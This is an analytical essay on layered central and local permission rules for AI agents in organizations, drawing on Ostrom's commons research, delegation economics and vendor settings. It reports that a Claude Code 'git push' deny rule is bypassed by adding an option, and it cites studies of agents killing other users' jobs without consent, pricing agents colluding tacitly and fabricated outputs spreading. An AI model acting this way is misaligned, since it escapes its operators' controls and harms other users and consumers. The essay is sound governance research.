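# Central Defaults and Local Overrides: Does Nested Rule-Making Suit AI Agents Inside Organizations?

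## AI agents, permissions and layers of rules

In nested rule-making for AI agents, the centre of an organization sets limits and defaults on what its agents may do, and departments or teams write their own rules within them. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as editing files, sending messages or changing records. The term "nested", meaning that smaller rule-making bodies sit inside larger ones, comes from research on how farmers, fishers and herders manage shared resources. Some of the arrangement's appeal also comes from that research, but the comparison needs care because a company is quite different from a fishing ground.

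### How an agent gets to act

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an agent as a system that takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further context, processes the results, may take an action, and returns a response. It may go back for more data or another tool several times before it finishes. A model that answers questions from its training data alone is not an agent in this sense. The paper's examples are ordinary office tasks: managing calendars, writing policy documents, recommending decisions, analysing security data, and building and deploying software.

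A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as one that sends an email or changes a field in a database. The model writes a request for the call, and conventional software carries it out. But a company's databases admit only known accounts, so the agent also needs a credential. Often this is an access token, a piece of data that shows which account a program is using and what that account may access. The agent may have its own account, or it may act "on behalf of" an employee, with some of that employee's access. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from humans, and they want each agent linked to a particular user so that someone stays accountable for what it did. The agent owner is the person or team responsible for a given agent.

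An agent's credentials limit what it can do, but those limits can easily be too loose. Security engineers have long addressed this problem through least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its task requires. This is manageable for a payroll program, because it does the same thing every month and an administrator can list what it needs. But an agent told to resolve a customer's complaint might need the customer's file, the email system, the payment record or none of them. Booth and colleagues put two open questions to the public. They ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several places, when the user may have no right to see the result.

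That unpredictability is one reason to want local rules. People in a claims department have a better idea than people in a security office of what a claims agent will need from day to day.

### Permissions

A permission is a rule that lets an agent take a kind of action, requires it to ask a person first, or blocks the action. Anthropic uses these three types in Claude Code, its programming agent, where allow, ask and deny rules control the agent's use of tools.

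The software around the model, rather than the model itself, enforces these rules. If a developer writes "never publish code without checking with me" into the agent's instructions, that influences what the model tries to do and may well work most of the time, but a deny rule blocks the action even if the model attempts it. Here, "permission" means only a rule that the software enforces.

Even so, a "deny" rule in a settings file may not prevent everything an organization meant to block, because it applies only to what matches its wording. In Claude Code, a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which send code to a shared repository, does not block the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push". Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and points users who need one to sandboxing, where the operating system restricts which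 files and networks a command can reach.

"Ask" has a different weakness, since somebody has to read each request. A unit whose agents make a few risky calls a day will hardly notice, but one whose agents make thousands of trivial calls will want to change the rule.

### Limits, defaults and overrides

A layer is a level at which someone makes rules, such as the enterprise, department, team or user. Commercial products already have such layers. GitHub, the code-hosting company, lets customers define and manage custom agents for a whole enterprise, one organization within it, or a single code repository.

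The top layer can set central limits, which no lower layer may loosen, and central defaults, which apply until a lower layer sets its own. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, the administrator guide for its programming agent Codex, calls these "requirements" and "managed defaults". An administrator might use a requirement to prevent users from running the agent with approvals switched off, and a managed default to start every session with network access off. A user could then turn network access on, unless a requirement forbids it.

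In practice, Codex's defaults can be firmer than the definitions imply, and its requirements weaker. A managed default takes precedence over the user's own configuration file, and Codex reapplies it at each start, so the user's change lasts only one session. Requirements that an administrator manages through OpenAI's cloud service reach the user's machine on a "best-effort basis". If the machine has no valid saved copy and the download fails, Codex runs without that layer, so administrators can't assume that these limits always apply.

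A local override is a lower layer's rule that replaces a central default. It can be stricter or looser than the default. In an example on Anthropic's developer platform, the server evaluates each tool call by default, but an override for the command shell tool requires the agent to always ask for permission. Umbraco, which makes web-publishing software, allows overrides in both directions. A user group's override can add tools to an agent's base set and remove others, and Umbraco suggests using this to fit tools to departments. A central rule limits how far groups can tighten access by preventing them from denying certain system tools.

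Except for a few keys, users and projects cannot override Claude Code's managed settings, but a developer can still add further restrictions. Lower layers therefore keep some rule-making power even where the central rules are strict, but they can use it only to make the rules stricter.

An override also differs from an exception, which is a departure from a rule that someone grants for a stated case, usually with an end date. Microsoft recommends an allow policy on a single thread of work as a "temporary override" for an on-call engineer. Despite the name, this is closer to an exception, because the department's standing rule doesn't change. When several layers have rules for the same action, the software also needs a combining rule, a procedure that turns the applicable permissions into one decision.

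### Elinor Ostrom's question

The case for letting lower layers write rules relies on the work of Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons* (1990), she asks how people who depend on one another can organize and govern themselves to gain lasting joint benefits when each is tempted to free-ride or shirk.

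Her cases are common-pool resources. It is hard to exclude people from using such a resource, and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. Fishing grounds and irrigation canals are the familiar examples, but her list also includes parking garages and mainframe computers, where each person's use of processing time leaves less for everyone else.

Economists and political theorists already had two answers to the problem. In the theory of the firm, people sign contracts with an entrepreneur and give up discretion over some choices. The entrepreneur monitors their performance, can dismiss them, and keeps any remaining profit. In the theory of the state, a ruler does something similar by force. Elinor Ostrom wanted to explain a third, in which the users make the rules, commit to them and monitor one another without anyone above them doing it. In her argument, the firm is an alternative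 to self-government.

From the long-lasting arrangements she studied, she drew eight design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules on using and maintaining the resource fit local conditions.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to the users.
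5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of violations.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, people organize all of this work in several nested layers.

How well later research supports these principles is a separate question. Nested rule-making takes its name from the eighth principle, which presupposes the other seven. A company that copies the layers but leaves out the participation, accountable monitors and easy ways to settle disputes has adopted little of the design.

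Ostrom also described the rules themselves as "nested". She wrote that every rule sits inside another set of rules that define how people can change it, much as computer languages build on one another. For an agent, "ask before sending an email" is a rule about daily work. A rule that lets the marketing department change it lies one level deeper, and the rule on who may withdraw that right lies deeper still. Changes at the deeper levels are usually harder to make and take more resources, which Ostrom saw as a benefit because people can then rely on what they expect of one another.

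### Nested is not the same as polycentric

Any company with departments is nested, but a polycentric system also needs several centres of decision, each with real independence, under some shared rules. Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) takes the idea from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In a directed order, a superior gives tasks to subordinates, and in the extreme case can command one subordinate to destroy another. In a polycentric order, many elements act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. In government, the difference is whether one office has the last word on determining, enforcing and altering legal relationships, or many officials share that authority through limited and relatively autonomous powers.

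Layers alone do not make a system polycentric. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, uses the phrase "fragmented, but not fully polycentric" for a federal system whose parts all fit neatly inside larger units, up to a single national authority. Most company organization charts would fit that description.

Read strictly, the definition therefore excludes the ordinary firm, because its board can take back any authority it has delegated. But Vincent Ostrom allowed that a mainly monocentric system, one with a single centre, may contain polycentric elements. Bruns (2018) similarly observes in *Practicing Polycentric Governance* that although corporate bureaucracies look hierarchical, many people inside them may have considerable discretion to help or hinder change. When Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced polycentricity to the study of city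 government in 1961, they held that only evidence from particular cases could show whether formally independent centres really functioned independently. One can also ask whether formally subordinate centres function independently in practice.

A company is polycentric only to the extent that its departments can make decisions the centre does not routinely reverse. The centre of nearly every firm has the formal power to reverse them, so that power alone does not show that departments lack independence. A low number of reversals is not conclusive evidence of independence, because a department that expects a veto may never propose anything the centre would dislike.

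The test helps distinguish variation in rules from local rule-making, which are easy to confuse. OpenAI lets administrators assign different requirements to different groups of users. A company could use this to tailor rules to each department while a single office writes all of them, leaving the departments with no rule-making of their own.

### A hypothetical insurer

A hypothetical insurer has claims, software and marketing units. Its central risk office has set two limits: no agent may send medical records outside the company or change its own permissions. The office has also set defaults, which each unit wants to change. Under these defaults, an agent may read its own unit's files but must ask before it changes a record, runs code or sends anything to an outsider.

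| Unit | What its agents do | Where it wants to loosen | Where it wants to tighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Read claim files and medical reports, update records, draft letters | Update the status of a claim without asking | Ask before opening a medical report |
| Software | Edit code, run tests, release new versions | Run code in a test environment without asking | Never change the live customer database |
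| Marketing | Research competitors, write and send campaign emails | Send an approved campaign without a check on each message | Nothing so far |

Each request is sensible on its own. Claims handlers know they can undo a wrong status update in a minute but cannot undo a breach of medical privacy. The programmers know which of their machines hold nothing of value.

The difficulty arises when one unit's agents affect other units or use their data. All three units send email from the same domain. If marketing's agents send so much that mail providers start treating the insurer as a spammer, emails about claims will stop arriving, and marketing may be the last to find out. This is a spillover, a cost that one unit's agents impose on other units or on outsiders. The units also share one allowance of computing time from the model's supplier, which makes their situation fairly close to that of Elinor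 Ostrom's mainframe. Combining data creates another problem. If somebody gives a marketing agent the dates and amounts of claims to help it choose whom to write to, the agent could work out which customers are probably ill without opening a medical report, and neither central limit would stop it.

The risk office could write every permission itself, but it would then need to know what the claims handlers and programmers know. It could leave permissions to the units and rely on someone noticing the spam problem in time. Or it could keep its limits and let the units override its defaults, in which case it would need a way to monitor the results and settle disputes. The question is whether this third option works better for AI agents than central control, and for which kinds of action.

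## What commons research found, and how far an organization resembles a commons

A fair test of Elinor Ostrom's principles needs failures as well as successes, and cases other than the ones she drew them from. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies published after her book that evaluated the principles, by name or not. They found good support for the principles overall, but the least support for nested layers.

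### How each principle fared

Cox and colleagues first scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Nine mainly theoretical works averaged 2.33, while every type of empirical study averaged at least 3.5, so most of the criticism came from theoretical argument rather than fieldwork.

They then took 77 cases from the more detailed studies. In each case, one or more communities managed a shared resource such as a forest or an irrigation system. They counted a case as a success if its source reported successful long-term environmental management and as a failure if it reported a clear breakdown, and they left ambiguous outcomes blank. They also recorded whether each principle was present, absent or impossible to judge. They split three of the principles in two because, for instance, a village can have forest guards without having any say over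 them.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Published effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 | <0.0001 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 0.74 | 0.001 |
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 0.69 | <0.0001 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.63 | 0.002 |
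| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 | <0.0001 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| Cheap, local settling of conflicts | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 | 0.019 |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 0.31 | 0.049 |
| Authorities respect the right to organize | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.032 |
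| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 0.26 | 0.065 |

The effect size is the phi coefficient, which is zero when a principle and success are unrelated and one when they always go together. With nested layers, 27 cases succeeded and 13 failed. Without them, 4 succeeded and 7 failed. That gives

φ = (27 × 7 − 4 × 13) / √(31 × 20 × 40 × 11) ≈ 0.26

The p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if the principle and success were unrelated. Nested layers was the only principle with a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05.

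Two of the published effect sizes don't follow from the counts printed beside them. Recalculating from the counts gives 0.63 for rules that fit local conditions and 0.82 for benefits that match contributions. Matching benefits to contributions then ranks slightly above accountable monitors, though it is based on only 22 cases. Nested layers rank last on both the published and the recalculated figures.

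The weak result for nesting is not strong evidence against it. Ostrom proposed nested layers for resources that are part of a larger system. A village with an isolated pasture may not need them, so mixing both kinds of case would make any benefit look smaller. Recording only whether layers existed also leaves out how much power each one had. Still, a company that adds layers to its agent rules but lets only central staff monitor compliance is using the principle with the weakest evidence behind it and leaving out one of the best supported.

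Cox and colleagues also suggest widening the principle. They think Ostrom had in mind vertical links between users and higher authorities, and they would add horizontal links between groups of users. At the hypothetical insurer, claims and marketing could agree on a daily limit for emails from the shared domain without waiting for the risk office to write one.

### Why the associations prove less than they seem to

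A principle can correlate with success without causing it. In one statistical study of 95 community forests in India, which Cox and colleagues discuss, forests with guards were in worse condition than forests without them. The researchers thought this was because villagers hired guards when their forests were already in trouble. Other studies linked guards to healthier forests and more cooperation over irrigation. Experiments can better separate cause from effect by assigning monitoring, penalties or outside rules to only some groups, and researchers have run experiments on all three.

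Principles also tend to fail together. At one forest in Nepal, the users hired, paid and supervised two guards. At another, Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, the users had no part in supervising them, and people were taking too much wood by the end of the study. But the municipality had also banned all harvesting at Dhulikhel, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected, so the rules didn't fit local conditions either. The comparison therefore can't show whether the overharvesting came from unaccountable guards or unsuitable rules.

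The principles and the success may share a common cause. Singleton and Taylor, two of the critics in the review, argued that Ostrom's successful groups were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". People who depend on one another may find it easier both to set up fair monitoring and to look after a forest. If so, a group without that dependence could copy the monitoring and benefit much less from it.

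The choice of cases is another weak point. Groups that never managed to organize leave researchers few rules to describe. Cox and colleagues also dropped cases with ambiguous outcomes, which may have made the contrast between success and failure look sharper than it is. They searched partly in a specialist library at Indiana University, where Ostrom and her colleagues worked, and this could have favoured sympathetic studies. However, studies that explicitly evaluated the principles were no more favourable to them than studies that did so only implicitly.

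The results also depend on how cases are coded. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), an earlier version of the review, covered 112 studies. It counted 44 results in favour of low-cost local conflict resolution and 2 against, the best ratio of any principle. In the version a year later, which used different studies and stricter coding, that principle ranked in the middle. Nested layers had the worst ratio in both versions, at 34 to 16 in the first.

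Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases, with three people coding each, and found enough disagreement with the earlier coding to call for better guidelines. They also defined success more strictly, requiring no serious conflict as well as a healthy resource. No single principle was enough for success, but successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, compared with 4.3 for unsuccessful ones.

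They then looked for combinations of principles that led to success. In irrigation and forestry, one successful combination had every principle except nested layers, while in fisheries all eleven were needed. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions mattered in all three. But only 27 cases had complete information, so the exact combinations are uncertain. The broader pattern is more believable, and it suggests that an organization shouldn't expect much from adopting one or two principles.

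None of this research covered companies. Cox and colleagues could not say whether the principles hold for large systems that are not communities, because they had not analysed any. They thought it plausible that some would, including those on nesting and resolving conflicts. Whether those principles also hold for a firm depends partly on what its units share.

### What units share when they deploy agents

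The insurer's units share at least five things that might count as common-pool resources. Each must meet both parts of the definition to qualify.

| Resource | Can the company keep a unit out? | Does use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | Yes, with separate keys and caps | Yes |
| Production systems | Yes, through credentials | Only where capacity is tight |
| Data | Yes, until someone copies it | No, but bad entries spoil it |
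| Reviewers' time | Only by blocking work or skipping the review | Yes |
| Reputation | Hardly, if the unit deals with outsiders | Not through ordinary use, but misconduct damages it |

Compute looks like the organizational resource that best matches a commons. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, uses it to illustrate the tragedy of the commons. In its example, an organization gives a team of agents a pool of credits that resets each day. Each agent draws on the pool whenever that helps its own task, so the credits run out early and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little. But the organization could give each unit a separate allowance at any time. It pools the credits so that busy units can use what quiet ones don't need. It can also buy more credits, whereas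 a fishing village cannot buy more fish to restore its catch.

Reviewers' time is closer to a real commons. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can act faster than people can meaningfully check them. The company could refuse a unit's requests for review, but then it would have to stop the unit's agents or let them act unchecked. A stricter local rule can also slow other units, although it is usually assumed to be harmless to them. If the claims unit requires its agents to ask before opening a medical report, and the same reviewers check marketing's campaigns, marketing waits longer.

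Production systems and data pose a different problem, which is damage rather than depletion. Reading a file leaves it intact for the next reader, but a faulty change to the insurer's customer database can stop work in every unit. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) follows Ostrom's later work on knowledge in arguing that the scarce part is the labour of storing, documenting and checking data. Agents can waste that labour quickly. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent's fabricated output can enter a shared record, where other agents treat it as fact and build on it.

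An insurer's reputation is more like clean air than a fish stock. Marketing's agents don't use it up by sending honest emails, but if they mislead customers, those customers will be suspicious of claims handlers too. Cox and colleagues expect pollution problems and consumption problems to need different arrangements. A quota suits compute because the company mainly needs to limit total use, but misleading emails call for a prohibition because the company should allow none.

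Agents may also share a resource badly by using too little of it, a problem that commons research did not anticipate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports tests on groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, called Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs. The average fell to 5.12 when every agent in a group received the same number in its instructions, and rose to 7.25 when each received a different number. Total requests for the main resource barely differed between these two conditions, so the gain came from how the requests were spread across groups. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition. Copies of one model can all hold back or all request the resource at once, and a quota does not help a group that is already taking too little.

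### Where a firm stops being like a commons

Even where a resource resembles a commons, the institution that governs it may not. For Garrido-Merchán, the principle that most sharply separates a commons from a firm is that the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. In a firm, the right to make rules comes from ownership. The insurer's claims handlers did not found the company or agree among themselves to set up a risk office. A sensible risk office would consult them, but the owner can withdraw that concession. The owner's power also weakens Ostrom's seventh principle, under which outside authorities respect the users' right to organize, because in a firm the authority that might override the users also owns the resource.

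Ownership also helps, because the firm keeps the gains from less waste, which gives its centre a reason to stop one unit from using up what another needs. Ostrom's fishers had to find a way to cooperate partly because no one above them had both the power and the motive to settle the matter. The insurer's risk office has the power and probably the motive, though it may not know which unit's request is more urgent.

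The agents are instruments, and the members of the arrangement, if there are any, are the units and the agent owners. A fisher who loses fishing rights for a season suffers and may behave better next year, but Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability don't deter an agent, and that it cannot be held answerable for what it does. However, the company can rewrite an agent's permissions overnight, which would be an extraordinary power for a village to have over its fishers.

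The biggest difference may be who gets hurt. Fishers who take too much ruin their own future catches, so a body made up of fishers has good reason to prevent overfishing. Much of the harm from a company's agents falls on customers, patients and other outsiders who have no vote in any unit, and sometimes the company gains from it. Reid and colleagues give the example of pricing agents that learn to keep prices high without any instruction to collude, at the expense of consumers. Even if every unit of a retailer helped write the rules, monitored the others faithfully and settled disputes quickly, this would not protect the shoppers.

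### Two ways to classify the firm

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies all eight of Ostrom's principles to firms that use AI. It treats a firm as a set of linked games between people and AI systems, and the principles as ways to change the payoffs to favor cooperation.

The worked example is a prisoner's dilemma scored in years of jail. If both players cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves two. A lone defector goes free while the other player serves three. Defecting therefore saves a year whatever the other player does. Harré adds a penalty of λk years for each defection, where k is the number of times that player has defected before and λ sets the severity. Once λk exceeds one, the penalty is larger than the year saved. If λ is 0.4, for example, the penalties are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 years, so a player who looks only at the current round stops gaining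 at the fourth defection.

The arithmetic is correct, but the model omits much of what made Ostrom's sanctions distinctive. It assumes that someone detects each defection and that the penalty matters to the defector, which is doubtful for an AI agent. Harré also describes the penalty as a rule imposed from the top of the firm, whereas in Ostrom's principle penalties come from other users or from officials who answer to them. A firm could therefore run Harré's scheme from head office without any self-government.

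Harré's case studies are suggestive at best. In one, an Amazon scheduling algorithm gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. Absences and safety incidents rose, workers protested, and the company eventually abandoned the system. Harré notes that the workers had no say in its design and no quick way to contest a schedule. The case fits the principles, but there is no comparison with a similar firm that gave workers a say, and the bad schedules alone would explain the protests just as well. Harré's other cases involve more than a single firm. Trading companies operate under exchanges and regulators, and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, brings together governments, businesses and technical experts.

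Reid and colleagues distinguish systems by who controls the agents. In "singular governance", one organization governs every agent in a system and can act on all of them. In "federated" governance, several organizations share an environment under agreed rules. They place the overuse of shared resources in the federated tier, where participants have different interests and none controls the whole. On that reading, overuse within an ordinary firm is a management problem that its centre can fix, rather than a commons problem.

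Their own framework makes this distinction less clear. They allow an "organisation" to mean a division or even a team, and they list agents that work across a company's internal boundaries as an example of federated governance. Their daily pool of credits also belongs to a single organization. So a company's legal form doesn't settle whether it counts as one party or several. The singular label fits if the insurer's risk office knows what every agent is doing and can step in. But if marketing configures its own agents, is judged on its own sales and reports to the risk office twice a year, the units look much more like separate parties.

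This second reading seems more useful because it is based on what happens rather than on what the organization chart permits. It also leaves room for Harré's approach, since Ostrom's principles have more to offer the more a firm has actually delegated. But it is not enough to make local rule-making attractive. Reid and colleagues think voluntary restraint fails in the federated tier because agents set up to spare a shared resource lose out to those that take freely, so they want the shared framework to enforce the limits.

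### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when agents with different users share a resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and ran up to five models in each. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served every user. In the others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message one another.

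In the setting closest to the insurer's compute allowance, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a budget too small to run every job. The agents had to infer which jobs mattered most from each researcher's deadlines and stakes. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, separate agents with messaging achieved 30%, and separate agents without messaging achieved 7%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

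Inaction was a problem as well as greed. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models interfered too much, killing or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did so. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an owner who cares only about total output might welcome behavior that harms the researchers whose jobs are killed.

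These results count against leaving agents to sort things out among themselves. They are weaker evidence on nested rule-making, because none of the groups could write standing rules, watch how they worked and revise them. Garrido-Merchán draws a similar distinction between a governed commons and open access, where anyone can take from a resource and no rule restrains them. A team of agents with one night, a tight budget and a message channel is closer to open access.

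As a remedy in the compute setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Claude teams improved at every size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator. In a second setting, four users were trying to get code fixes released before a deadline. Opus 5 teams without a lead did about as well as those with one once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority.

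In a fully booked clinic, agents for urgent patients often offered a later date or a waiting list when they should have moved a routine appointment. A common procedure raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator, while each patient still had a separate agent. The teams had lacked a shared rule about whose need came first, and a centre can supply such a rule without taking over the agents.

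In the last setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and agents often checked out before reading a message with another user's request. House rules against this in the agents' instructions helped the Claude teams, but those teams still did much worse than the coordinator. When the researchers reran failed attempts, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. With a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when rerun, compared with 45% when they were rerun unchanged. At the insurer, a shared order of priority might be enough for the compute allowance, but the mail software should probably enforce the limit on emails from the common domain.

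## How much discretion to give local units

Even under a shared priority or an enforced cap, the centre must decide how much to leave to each unit. Economists have studied this as the delegation problem since the late 1970s, often with headquarters and division managers in mind. Kováč and Krähmer (2013), in *Optimal Sequential Delegation*, describe it as a trade-off between using an expert's information and losing control to someone who wants something slightly different. In many settings, the best arrangement is for the centre to set a floor or a ceiling, such as a budget cap, and let the expert choose freely within it. A central limit on what AI agents may do has the same form.

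### A model with one limit

The standard model comes from the economist Bengt Holmström, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates it. Applied to agents, the model represents the right level of autonomy for a unit's agents as a number t between 0, where they ask a person before every action, and 1, where they act freely. Every value is equally likely, and only the unit knows which one is right. The unit wants t + b, where b is its bias. Claims handlers, for instance, save time when an agent doesn't stop to ask, but other people bear much of the harm from a privacy breach. The company's loss is the square of the gap between the actual level and t, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

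If the risk office must choose one level for every case, its best choice is 0.5. The average loss is then

∫₀¹ (0.5 − t)² dt = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

Under full discretion the unit always picks t + b, so the error is b and the loss is b². The loss is 0.040 when b is 0.2 and 0.160 when b is 0.4. Full discretion beats the central rule only when b is below about 0.289, the square root of 1/12.

Now let the office set a limit c and leave the rest to the unit. The unit takes t + b whenever that is within the limit, and otherwise takes c. The average loss is

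L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

where the first term covers the cases in which the unit gets its own choice and the second covers the cases in which the limit stops it. The loss is smallest at c = 1 − b. With b at 0.2, that means a limit of 0.8, which stops the unit whenever t is above 0.6. The average of t over those cases is 0.8, so the limit is exactly what the company would choose if it knew only that the unit wanted to exceed it. Substituting 1 − b for c gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3.

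| | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under one central rule | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Loss under full discretion | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Best central limit | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Loss under that limit with discretion below it | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Cases in which the unit gets its own choice | 60% | 20% |

To see why the limit beats the central rule, suppose the office turns its rule of 0.5 into a limit of 0.5. The unit will go lower only when t + b is less than 0.5, and its choice is then closer to t than 0.5 is, so the change can only help. Moving the limit to 1 − b helps further. The advantage disappears when b reaches 0.5, because the unit then never wants less than 0.5 and always chooses the limit, which has the same effect as one central rule.

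The gain shrinks well before that point. At b = 0.2, the limit with discretion removes almost two-thirds of the central rule's loss, but at b = 0.4 it removes only a tenth. The cost of running a local rule-making process could easily exceed that smaller gain.

How much the bias matters depends on how much the right level varies. If t ranges over a width w instead of the whole scale, a central rule loses w²/12, and discretion stops being useful once b reaches w/2. Where every well-informed unit would choose nearly the same level, a central rule loses almost nothing, and even a small bias is a reason to keep it. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found more general conditions under which the centre should permit a single unbroken range of decisions, and showed that they hold when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

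### Asking the unit instead

A risk office might prefer to ask each unit what it needs and then decide for itself, but a biased unit has a reason to exaggerate. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of strategic advice, which has the same assumptions in its main example, a unit with b = 0.2 can credibly report only whether t is above or below 0.1. The office would respond with levels of 0.55 and 0.05 respectively. A unit at exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is halfway between them, so it is equally happy with either response. A finer report would tempt the unit to overstate. The loss is 0.061, which is better than under a central rule but worse than under full discretion. At b = 0.4 the unit can report nothing credible, and the loss is 0.083, the same as under a central rule.

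Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached the same conclusion more generally. The centre does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the centre's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the centre worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

People may share more information than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2017), in *Communication versus (restricted) delegation*, let managers either keep a decision or delegate it to a better-informed worker while ruling out some of the options. In an earlier version of the paper, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof report that workers who could only advise sent more informative messages than the simplest equilibria predict. They found that neither the workers' dislike of lying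 nor the managers' credulity seemed to explain this. The results fit a different equilibrium, in which advice beats even the best form of restricted delegation. Consulting the units is therefore a stronger alternative to local rule-making than the comparison of 0.061 with 0.029 suggests.

It does take up the centre's time, though. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which project is best. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't find out, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing without information could turn out worse.

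This also affects the unit's incentives. If the risk office informs itself about 60% of requests, the unit's findings determine the outcome in at most 40%, so the unit has less reason to study what its agents need. Delegation restores that reason, provided the unit expects the office to respect its choice. Ball and Gao (2024) find that the centre can also encourage a unit to inform itself by removing the middle options from the permitted range, which makes staying uninformed less attractive. For instance, the insurer could require units to choose between "allow" and "deny" for a new tool after a month, rather than leave it on "ask" indefinitely.

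A risk office that receives hundreds of requests but has time to study only a few dozen will approve most of the rest, which gives the units close to full discretion even though the centre formally decides everything. When b is 0.4, full discretion loses 0.160, nearly twice as much as a flat rule.

### How much central rule-writers miss

In the model, the centre's ignorance is an assumption. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how it arises in practice, using an invented software company with six departments. A written policy describes each department's tools and typical work. Noyan derived a ceiling for each department from this policy, meaning all the permissions, out of 15, that its agents could ever hold. A language model then wrote 600 requests that employees might plausibly make, without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate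 step, a language model labelled the minimum permissions each request needed.

In 46 cases, a request needed a permission that its department's ceiling didn't include. That is at most 8% of the requests, but some of the gaps were basic. The ceilings for engineering, security and data analysis didn't let agents read email, although all three departments routinely receive messages from outside. Analysts' agents couldn't fetch data from the web, and the finance department's agents couldn't use the issue tracker.

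Noyan fixed these gaps with three sets of additions to the ceilings, but clarifications ruled out two other kinds of request. For example, the legal department had to send requests about customers' personal data through the data department rather than query the database itself. A missing permission may therefore mean that the central rule is wrong or that the unit is doing the task the wrong way.

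After the revision, only 3 cases remained. Some of that drop came from changing the policy that the language model read before writing a new set of requests, so the drop overstates how much the ceilings improved. The requests are also synthetic, and a single reviewer checked only 60 of them. Still, the ceilings missed email even though Noyan had a tidy description of every department's work when setting them, which is more than most risk offices have.

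The repair complicates the case for local rule-making because no department had to write a rule. One person acting as the centre looked at sample requests and fixed the ceilings. This supports having the centre learn from its units at least as well as it supports letting units decide for themselves.

The follow-up raises a different problem, that a department may be too broad a unit for setting permissions. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, weighted each permission by risk and compared several schemes with one in which every agent holds all 15 permissions. On 100 test requests, the departments' ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small classifier that predicted which permissions each task needed raised this to 84.4%. Most of the unnecessary access therefore came from differences between tasks within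 a department. The ceilings overrode the classifier in only two cases, both times removing access that the task needed.

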